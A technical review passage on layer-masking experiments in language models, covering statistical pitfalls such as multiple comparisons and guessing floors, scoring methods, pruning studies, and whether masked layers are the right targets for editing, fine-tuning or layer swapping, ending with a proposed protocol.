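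Sampling error matters most for reference replacement, where drops are often only a few points. It is too small to explain the losses of 60 points or more in some studies that removed a whole layer and tested the model on hundreds of problems.

### Testing 64 modules at once

If none of the 64 modules in a 32-layer model mattered and a researcher tested each at the 5 per cent level, about three would appear significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96 per cent. In the 100-question example, where the standard error is 4.1 points, the largest of 64 chance drops would typically be nearly ten points.

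The tests aren't independent, because every drop is measured from the same unmasked score. If that score is too high by chance, all 64 drops are too large. False alarms therefore tend to occur together, and one inflated score can make a whole region of the network look important. Averaging several unmasked runs reduces this risk.

The standard correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent limit by the number of tests. With 64 tests the limit becomes 0.08 per cent, and a drop has to be about 3.4 standard errors instead of 2 to count as significant. If 18 per cent of answers change, as in the example, you need about 300 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point drop in one module, and about 1,250 for a five-point drop.

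*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known 2009 demonstration of this problem. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "responsive" regions because they hadn't corrected for the number of places they tested. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where some internal signals correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the 5 per cent significance level.

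It recommends comparing every finding with the results of the same analysis on a system that lacks the proposed mechanism. Twenty such comparisons are enough to reach the 5 per cent level, because a real result that exceeds all 20 has a p-value of 1/21. For masking, the comparison could use sham replacements. A researcher could also account for the number of modules by running 20 complete sham sweeps and recording the largest drop from each. A real drop larger than all 20 would pass the test. The sham sweeps would require 20 × 64 = 1,280 evaluations.

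### Floors, ceilings and guessing

A score can't fall far if it starts near the level of guessing. A model with 40 per cent accuracy on four-option questions can lose only 15 points before it reaches the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This limit affects the comparison between LLaVA's general and mathematical scores. A score near the top may also fall little, because the model may get easy questions right by such a wide margin that damage doesn't change its answers.

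Suppose masking a layer lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 1 on every question. Accuracy falls by 3 points on an easy test, from 98.2 to 95.3 per cent, but by 23 points on a harder one, from 73.1 to 50 per cent. The layer looks eight times as important on the harder test, although the damage to the model is the same. Measuring the probability of the correct answer, as well as accuracy, helps to reveal damage that is hard to see when accuracy is close to 100 per cent.

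Dividing by the original score doesn't correct for guessing. A fall from 90 to 80 is an 11 per cent loss and a fall from 30 to 20 is a 33 per cent loss, but whether the second is worse depends on the guessing rate. In results that Shrestha and colleagues reproduce from an earlier study, a heavily pruned Llama model "retained" an average of 47 per cent of its performance on seven multiple-choice tests. It retained 66 per cent on WinoGrande, which offers two options per question. Those figures imply that its accuracy fell from about 74 to 49 per cent, which is no better than random guessing.

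A more suitable measure is the share of above-chance performance that the model loses:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{S - S_{\mathrm{masked}}}{S - S_{\mathrm{chance}}}$$

For WinoGrande, this measure is (74 − 49)/(74 − 50), or slightly more than 1, so none of the above-chance performance remained. Like the normalised drop, it becomes unstable when the original score is close to chance.

### Small errors in long answers

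Damage that hardly affects a short answer can ruin a long one, as in the example of the merged model's longer answers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model in which each step succeeds with probability *p*, steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. A task of *t* steps then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^t$$

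If masking lowers the reliability of each step from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the success rate on a 100-step task falls from 90 to 37 per cent. A one-step test shows a drop of only 0.9 points, which most experiments would miss. The layer would seem specialised for reasoning even if the damage affected every kind of token equally. (A double dissociation would count against this explanation.)

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then supplied one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of its runs without error by turn 15. Part of the reason was that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the researchers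 planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, later accuracy fell further. Models that reasoned at length before answering didn't show this effect. A damaged model could therefore do worse than the formula predicts, or better if it notices and corrects its errors.

A researcher can also estimate the reliability of each step from a score, but the estimate depends on what counts as a step. Suppose removing a layer lowers accuracy on word problems from 90 to 20 per cent. If each solution has five calculations, the reliability of each must have fallen from 97.9 to 72.5 per cent, which is serious damage to arithmetic. If the steps are instead the solution's 200 tokens, the error rate per token needs to rise only from about 0.05 to 0.8 per cent.

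A test with one-token answers can distinguish these cases. Shrestha and colleagues' results on short sums show that compounding does not fully explain the drop for Llama. Compounding is still a plausible explanation for small drops under reference replacement, but nobody has checked those with such a test.

### Likelihood scoring and free generation

Researchers can give a language model a multiple-choice test in two ways. In likelihood scoring, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its answer. In free generation, the model writes a response and a program extracts the answer. Damage that makes every option less probable by the same factor doesn't affect likelihood scoring. A generated response can also fail because the model becomes incoherent, uses the wrong format or doesn't stop.

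Song and colleagues tested how the way a model answers affects which layers appear important. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. Under two forms of likelihood scoring, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deeper layers also lowered scores substantially. This is their most informative comparison because the models and subject matter stayed the same and only the way of answering changed.

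Their other experiments show how much the map varies between tasks and models. The drops are in percentage points.

| Model and test | Scoring | Largest drops | Layers with the largest drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Likelihood | Up to 30 | Early |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Likelihood | Up to 6 | Early, with some loss in the middle |
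| Llama-3.1-8B, looking up a stored value | Likelihood | Up to 80 | First few |
| LLaMA-1 7B, looking up a stored value | Likelihood | Up to 60 | First two, with smaller drops at layers 8 and 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Generation | 60 or more | Early and middle |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | Generation | More than 50 | 6, 23 and 35 |

Removing a layer from the same Llama model lowers its score by at most 6 points on one mathematics test, MathQA, but by 60 or more on another, GSM8K. The tests differ in their questions, scoring, answer length and how far the score can drop, so this contrast can't tell us which difference is responsible. The same caution applies to concluding from HellaSwag and GSM8K that common sense is shallow and reasoning deep.

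Song and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers. That fits Qwen3-8B better than Llama, whose largest GSM8K losses came from early and middle layers. Qwen's critical layers were similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. On another test, OpenBookQA, giving Llama relevant evidence with each question raised accuracy and made the drops smaller, especially in middle and deeper layers.

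Song and colleagues also removed single attention heads. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, removing certain heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most others had little effect. In the distilled Llama model, the largest drops were only about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30. Song and colleagues describe these too as evidence of specialised heads. But even on GSM8K's full test set of 1,319 problems, a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of 1.1 points. Each of these drops is also the largest of 32 in its layer, so those in layers 18 and 30 could well be due to chance.

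The result also depended on how many projections were replaced at once. Restoring one output projection at a time had lowered the distilled model's accuracy by at most 6 points. When Song and colleagues restored them cumulatively, accuracy fell by up to 40 points after the first few, then gradually approached the original Llama's score. Adding the distilled projections cumulatively to the original model raised accuracy steadily, with no sudden jump. The sharp early loss may partly reflect a mismatch between original early layers and distilled later ones, and therefore doesn't show that the first few matrices contain most of the improvement.

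*Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, also found that the choice of measure affects the result. It searched for removable layers in three model families, using seven search methods and two objectives. Changing the objective changed which layers were selected, but search methods with the same objective mostly agreed. Layer rankings by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, often didn't match rankings by reasoning accuracy. The paper suggests that a universal ranking of layers may not exist.

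Avoiding benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. A common shortcut treats a layer as unimportant if it barely changes the direction of the residual stream. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (ICLR 2026) proves that such a layer can still be crucial, and finds only a weak or moderate correlation between this measure and the actual loss of accuracy. It recommends measuring the loss of accuracy directly, as masking does, but the result still depends on the test.

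### What pruning studies add

The choice of test strongly influenced early views about deep layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed blocks of layers from several open models and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. In some models, they could remove up to half the layers before performance on common question-answering tests fell much. This shows that the removed layers aren't necessary for those tests after repair, but they might be for other tasks.

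Shrestha and colleagues tested this possibility by removing about a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuning the remaining layers on answers written by the intact model. One Llama model recovered 90 per cent of its original performance on seven multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on four generation tests covering mathematics, code and summarisation.

Guessing accounts for part of this gap. Random answers would score about 32 per cent on the multiple-choice tests, where the intact model averaged 64 per cent and the repaired one 59, so the repaired model recovered about 84 per cent of the above-chance performance. Recovery also differed widely between the generation tests. The repaired model recovered 76 per cent of the intact model's score on GSM8K but only 39 per cent on MBPP+, a test of short computer programs. A comparable Qwen model recovered 33 per cent on GSM8K,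 so the gap is real, but its size depends on the model and the test.

In a more favourable experiment, they trained all the remaining weights on solutions to GSM8K's own training problems. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Layers removed | Intact model | After removal | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |
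| Mistral-7B | 8 | 46.1 | – | 11.3 |

The large recoveries in Llama and Qwen mean that much of the initial loss didn't come from removing an irreplaceable ability. The remaining layers could learn to work together again, or learn another way to solve the problems. The lasting loss may mean that the missing layers did something the others can't easily learn, or that the fine-tuning was too short. Longer training isn't guaranteed to fix this, though. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a Llama model that its developers had cut to half its depth and trained on about 94 billion further tokens. After additional fine-tuning, it still scored only 23.9 per cent on GSM8K and had trouble with simple sums.

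In the same experiments, Shrestha and colleagues removed Llama's last two layers and fine-tuned the rest. The model kept 87 per cent of its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, but less than 4 per cent of its score on summarisation, an apparently easier task. The last two layers probably don't contain the ability to summarise. Llama may have written valid summaries and then carried on rambling, as Mistral did with its answers after layer 24 was removed. Extra text may do little harm to a mathematics score if the grader finds the right number, but it can ruin a score that compares a whole summary with a reference. Only the raw outputs would show whether this happened in Llama.

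### A protocol for masking experiments

The following steps would address most of these problems without much new machinery.

1. **Set the analysis in advance.** Choose the tests, scoring method and number of modules before running the sweep. Use one half of the questions to find promising modules and the other half to estimate their drops, so that lucky results don't inflate the estimates.
2. **Compare the unmasked model with itself.** *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this null test on two samples from one model. Any "drop" between them is noise, and a masking effect has to be clearly larger.
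3. **Add random controls of matching size.** For each module that stands out, run sham replacements, and mask randomly chosen modules of the same type and size at similar depths.
4. **Include a control task.** It should have a similar starting score, guessing rate and answer length. Copying a long passage tests general reliability, and a running total with the plan supplied tests calculation without planning. One-token sums help to separate local damage from compounding.
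5. **Test both directions.** Run both the removal test and the insertion test. If the results disagree, test the module together with others before ranking it.
6. **Use more than one replacement.** Run reference replacement alongside zeros and average outputs. A large difference between the last two suggests that part of the harm comes from the replacement.
7. **Report scores with paired intervals.** Give the masked and unmasked scores, the guessing rate, the number of questions and runs, and the number of modules tested. Average at least ten runs on very small tests, and correct for multiple comparisons.
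8. **Read and publish the raw outputs.** Count unreadable, repetitive and unfinished answers separately from wrong ones, and check whether the errors are in the plan, the arithmetic or the final format.

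## Are the layers that masking picks out the right ones to train or edit?

Researchers often use a map of important layers to decide which layers to fine-tune, edit or copy into another model. This assumes that a capability is easiest to change where the model already holds it. The best-known test contradicted this assumption, and later results are mixed.

### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, could already complete correctly. They measured how strongly each layer was involved in recalling a fact, and how well an edit to that layer could replace the fact with a false one.

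To locate a fact they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations.
2. Add random noise to the token vectors for "Space Needle". This lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the saved MLP activations at one token in five neighbouring layers.

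The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

The edits mainly used ROME, which makes a small change to the down matrix of one MLP so that the prompt produces a new answer. ROME's developers had chosen layer 6 of GPT-J because tracing effects, averaged over many facts, pointed to the early and middle layers. But tracing was a poor guide for individual facts. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and how easily it could be edited there was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

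Hase and colleagues then tried to predict the success of each edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every edited layer except the last, so most of the 94.7 per cent must come from the contrast between the last layer and the others. That left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result was similar for other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those cases the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

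Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to store it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. They still see some use for tracing, which helped show that the last token in the subject's name matters most. ROME works better on average when it targets that token.

### Does the same doubt apply to masking?

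Masking changes weights instead of activations, so it could in principle be a better guide to editing.

We can expect the same problem with masking for two reasons. First, Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated their analysis with a method that sets activations to zero, which is closer to destructive replacement. Second, their explanation concerns editing rather than tracing. If an edit can override a fact from many different layers, even a perfect map of where the model stores the fact wouldn't identify a single best layer to edit.

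Reference replacement does predict the result of one kind of edit, restoring a layer's old weights, because the experiment makes that same edit. If restoring the old weights in layer 12 removes an unwanted behavior, a developer can use that edit and measure how much it lowers scores on other tests. The experiment doesn't show where to add a new behavior.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing masking directly. It covers LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in hidden words (the "masked" in the title) in any order instead of writing from left to right. The researchers switched off the MLPs in blocks of ten layers and compared the damage with the results of causal tracing. The two methods ranked the blocks almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98.

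The rankings also matched the best layers for editing in LLaDA, with a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well in later layers where tracing effects had already declined. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict the GPT-J study, because that study compared individual facts instead of averages for each depth. Neighbouring blocks share most of their layers, so two smooth curves can correlate strongly even with few independent measurements.

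Even for one fact, the layer identified can depend on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the answer "Paris" for three sentences about the Eiffel Tower and got layers 12, 16 and 20. A masking score averages over many questions, so it could hide such variation.

Some researchers treat a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, editing the suspected location seemed to give strong evidence, but the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as retraining the whole model. Successfully editing a layer that masking picked out is therefore weak evidence that it is the right layer, unless equally careful edits elsewhere fail.

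### Training one layer at a time

Training raises the same question as editing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, used reinforcement learning to train single layers of seven Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models while the rest of each model stayed frozen. The tasks included mathematics, programming and acting as an agent. They define a layer's contribution as the share of the full improvement that training it alone recovers:

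$$C_l = \frac{S(\text{only layer } l \text{ trained}) - S(\text{reference})}{S(\text{all layers trained}) - S(\text{reference})}$$

In one study, training a single layer could recover most of the improvement from training the whole model, and sometimes exceeded it. The best layers to train were in the middle, while those near the input and output contributed much less. The layer rankings correlated strongly across tasks, datasets, model families and three training algorithms. Because the study ranked layers against one another, its finding about the middle layers doesn't depend on a single hand-picked layer.

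The layers' contributions don't show that ordinary reinforcement learning also stores its gains in the middle layers. If ten layers each recover 80 per cent of the improvement when trained alone, their contributions add up to 8. Shares of the single gain in a fully trained model would add up to 1.

The contribution looks like the normalised result of an insertion test, but the weights come from a different training run. Suppose the reference model scores 40 and the fully trained model scores 60. The table shows how one middle layer could give three very different results.

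| Experiment on the same layer | Score | Share of the 20-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Train only this layer | 57 | 0.85 recovered |
| Insert its weights from the fully trained model into the reference model | 43 | 0.15 recovered |
| Restore its reference weights in the fully trained model | 59 | 0.05 lost |

Training has to make all its changes in the unfrozen weights, as in the earlier experiments that trained only output projections or froze thirds of a vision-language model. When nothing is frozen, the same improvement may come from small changes in many layers.

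The layer that training changes may not be the one that performs the new computation. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) shows this in Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its input through the same stack of layers several times. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter (a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix) at different depths, then measured how many lines of a task the model could work through.

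| Adapter | Lines after two loops | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, active in every loop | 7.1 | 17 | At least 24 |
| Layer 20, active in every loop | 4.2 | 12.3 | At least 24 |
| Layer 6, active only in the last loop | – | – | 21.6 |
| Layer 20, active only in the last loop | – | – | 2.6 |
| None | – | – | 2.5 |

The adapter at layer 20 helped only if another loop followed, so its output could pass through the middle layers again. In the last loop, it learned the answer format but added almost nothing else. The middle layers evidently did the extra computation, although training hadn't changed their weights. Training a single late layer may work poorly in ordinary models for the same reason, since few layers remain to use its output. This wouldn't explain the poor results for the earliest layers.

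### Where ordinary training puts the gain

To find where ordinary training stored an improvement, researchers must restore weights in a model that trained without frozen layers. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for models that control robots. These models build up an action in several steps, and their timestep modules, which contain between 15 and 28 per cent of the weights, process information about the current step.

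After training the whole model with reinforcement learning, the researchers restored the original weights either in the timestep modules or in the attention and MLP modules. The model always kept more of its improvement when the timestep modules kept their trained weights. With the original weights restored in its attention and MLP modules, one model, π0.5, came within 1.6 points of its fully trained version on three sets of tasks. Keeping only the trained attention and MLP weights lowered scores by up to 39.7 points.

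Here the removal and insertion tests agree, and the smaller group of weights accounts for more of the gain. But the result is about types of module, and most language models have no timestep modules.

There is indirect evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning affects the middle layers of language models most. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tracked activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B as it learned to play a game, and found that they reorganised most around layer 12 and changed less in early and late layers. One statistic, which measures how clearly the activations separate the turns of the game, fell from 5,285 to 316 at that layer, then rose again in later ones. This agrees with the single-layer results. But a change in activations at layer 12 can come from new weights in any earlier layer, and it may not be the cause of a better score.

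### Copying layers between models

Masking has a more practical use in combining models. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in languages with little mathematical training data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics problems and another on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They then replaced the first few and last few layers of the mathematics model with those of the other model. Some versions average the two models' weights at the boundaries to soften the transition.

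The combined models beat the two models they were made from, and models merged in other ways, by an average of 10 per cent on a translated set of grade-school problems. For Swahili, they also beat models fine-tuned on a mixture of Swahili and mathematics data.

The idea came from a reference replacement in which Bandarkar and colleagues restored the original weights in the first five and last two of the mathematics model's 32 layers. The model kept its improved score. They concluded that the fine-tuning changes in those layers weren't critical for mathematics, so they could use the language model's layers there instead.

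That conclusion is sound, but it reveals little about what the early layers do. Fine-tuning on mathematics had changed the first 16 layers little, so restoring five of them could hardly have caused a drop. The seven layers are also only 22 per cent of the stack. The researchers had earlier restored the rows of each matrix that changed least, wherever they were, and found that they had to keep the changes to more than 70–80 per cent of the weights. Choosing by location therefore didn't let them restore a clearly larger share of the model.

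Layer swapping beat a method that averages the two models in every layer, so treating layers differently helped. That comparison doesn't test whether seven other layers would have done as well. The exact boundary seems to matter little, because anything from three early layers alone to five early and two late ones worked about equally well.

Ahuja and Blevins found that translation in gemma-3-4b depended on the new weights in late layers but not on those in the first six, which supports only half of the recipe. The two studies used different models and training data, so the first layers may matter for language training in one study's setup but not in the other's.

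### Removing part of a weight change

Restoring a whole layer undoes everything fine-tuning did there, useful or harmful. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) instead restore part of every weight matrix, aiming to recover abilities that a model lost during fine-tuning while keeping what it gained.

Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Abro and Tahir assume that the few strongest patterns in a weight change come from learning the task, and that the many weak ones are mostly noise left by training. Their method, DG-Hard, keeps the patterns above a threshold τ and discards the rest:

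$$W^* = W^{\mathrm{ref}} + \sum_{i:\, s_i > \tau} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here *s* is the strength of a pattern, and *u* and *v* are the vectors that define it. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median strength. In one MLP matrix of a small Llama model, that threshold kept 30 of 3,072 patterns.

They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven tasks each and tested every model on nine other tasks. As an alternative, they halved all the weight changes, which is an existing method called WiSE-FT. The next table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the Qwen models.

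| Fine-tuning task | Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Changes halved | DG-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Same task | 63.1 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| Medical questions | GSM8K | 93.0 | 1.1 | 85.9 | 81.6 |
| Medical questions | HellaSwag | 50.6 | 87.8 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| WinoGrande | Same task | 63.9 | 89.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| WinoGrande | GSM8K | 93.0 | 57.1 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| WinoGrande | HellaSwag | 50.6 | 87.3 | 60.3 | 85.3 |

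Fine-tuning on medical questions reduced the model's score on grade-school mathematics to almost nothing, but either method restored most of it, so the weights had evidently kept most of what the model needed for mathematics. Halving recovered slightly more of the lost performance in both models, but in the WinoGrande model it also removed most of the improvement on HellaSwag.

Over all 14 models, DG-Hard undid 81 per cent of the damage and kept 73 per cent of the incidental gains, while halving undid 76 per cent and kept 56 per cent. On a score that balances the fine-tuned task against the other tests, DG-Hard won six of the seven comparisons for Qwen but only one for Llama, where halving won four. Each result comes from a single training run.

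DG-Hard covers all the large weight matrices, so these results don't depend on choosing layers. Abro and Tahir also found that most of the discarded noise was in the gate and up matrices of the MLPs. They report that a layer-masking test supports their choice of where to apply the repair. The amount of noise in a module couldn't justify that choice on its own, because they calculate it from the size and shape of the weight change, not from its effect on any score. The most useful control would remove equally large changes from randomly chosen modules.

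*FRISM* applies a similar idea to merging. It splits a reasoning model's weight changes into groups of such patterns and learns how much of each group to add to a vision-language model. If useful and harmful changes often share a layer, as both methods assume, selecting whole layers cannot separate them.

### Ranking layers by the edit that removes a capability

Another way to locate a capability is to train an edit that removes it and see where the edit is largest. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) adds small LoRA adapters to every attention and MLP module and trains them until the model can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Penalties keep the edit small and limit its effect on ordinary text. A layer's importance is the total size of its adapters' changes.

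In Llama-3.2-1B, the edits for basic language tasks peaked in early to middle layers, those for complex reasoning in middle to late layers, and those for creative tasks in even later layers. Among 67 tests of grammar, tests of word forms peaked earliest and tests of sentence structure later, while tests of meaning peaked at layers throughout the network.

Fu and colleagues argue that a layer with a large edit needs more modification before the capability disappears, and so encodes it more strongly. But they train all the edits together, and a simple example shows that the largest edit can fall in the layer that needs the least change. Suppose the model prefers right answers by a margin of 10. Each unit of change reduces the margin by 3 in layer A and by 1 in layer B. If the penalty is the sum of the squared changes, the cheapest solution is 3 units in A and 1 in B:

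$$3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10, \qquad 3^2 + 1^2 = 10$$

Changing A alone would take 3.3 units, with a penalty of 11.1, and changing B alone would take 10 units, with a penalty of 100. The larger edit is in A because edits there are more effective. This kind of ranking is therefore better evidence of where a capability is easy to disrupt than of where the model stores it.

They compare their method with eight others that also select components by some measure of importance, but not with a random or uniform choice. On indirect object identification, their edit lowered accuracy by 43 points and raised perplexity only from 11.1 to 11.2. Editing the components that causal tracing selected lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104.

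This difference may have little to do with location. For the other methods, the researchers added noise to the ten selected components, whereas they trained their own edit to leave ordinary text unaffected. Training the same kind of edit in ten random components would show whether the difference comes from the location or the training. The accuracy figures are also imprecise because each task had only 20 to 40 test examples (a tenth of the total), so a 20-point drop amounts to four to eight questions.

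### Chosen layers against random ones

Several studies from 2026 do include such controls, though none selected its layers by replacing weights. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) reversed its own earlier conclusion. A previous version had reported that retraining three diagnosed groups of layers repaired some of a network's errors, and took this as evidence that the diagnosis found the right layers. The network had only seven groups, so the researcher could test all 35 possible sets of three. The diagnosed set ranked eleventh, which is not significantly better than a random choice (p = 0.31).

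The diagnosis may still have been somewhat informative. Sets that included its top-ranked group corrected an average of 6.2 errors out of 453, while sets without it added an average of 1.4.

Random layers also did as well as chosen ones in *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026). The researchers used activations to choose 8 of the 36 layers in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained adapters in them for a scheduling task. Accuracy was 39.8 per cent with the chosen layers and 40.7 per cent with random ones, a difference well within the noise. The researchers suggest that the choice of layers might matter more in larger models or on harder tasks.

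*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) reports the clearest success for a causal map. It used path patching, a version of activation patching that follows particular connections, to choose which layers of a 36-layer model would get adapters. The perplexities in the table (lower is better) are calculated from the differences the paper reports on a set of Chinese instructions.

| Layers with adapters | Perplexity |
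|---|---|
| 12 chosen by path patching | 12.3 |
| First 12 | 14.0 |
| Last 12 | 15.0 |
| 12 random | 16.4 |
| All 36 | 5.75 |

Training adapters in 12 layers chosen with path patching gave 25 per cent lower perplexity than training them in 12 random layers, the largest advantage among the numbers of layers the researchers tried. Using the first 12 layers gave more than half of that benefit, and adapters in every layer worked far better than any selection.

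Reducing training in low-ranked layers can also be harmful. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) found that the top 30 per cent of layers received only 35.7 per cent of the training signal in reinforcement learning. When the researchers shrank the adapters in low-ranked layers, test accuracy fell even though the reward during training stayed the same. They suspect that these layers handle things like output format and numerical precision, which get worse only when the layers have too little capacity to adapt.

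Whether a map helps can also depend on the model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used causal experiments to find the layers behind mistakes that human overseers had corrected in AI agents. The researchers trained adapters on the corrections, either only in those layers or in the default way. In a Qwen model, training only layers 24–31 beat the default in all three runs and reduced the overseer's burden by 84 to 86 per cent without lowering a general test score. The approach failed in gemma, Nemo, OLMo-3 and Phi-4 models, though not always in the same way.

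The researchers compared the approach with default training, not with training random bands of layers, so even the Qwen result can't show that those particular layers were the reason. They also wrote down two rules for predicting when the approach would work, one based on how deep in the network the causal effect peaked. Both rules failed when tested on new model families.
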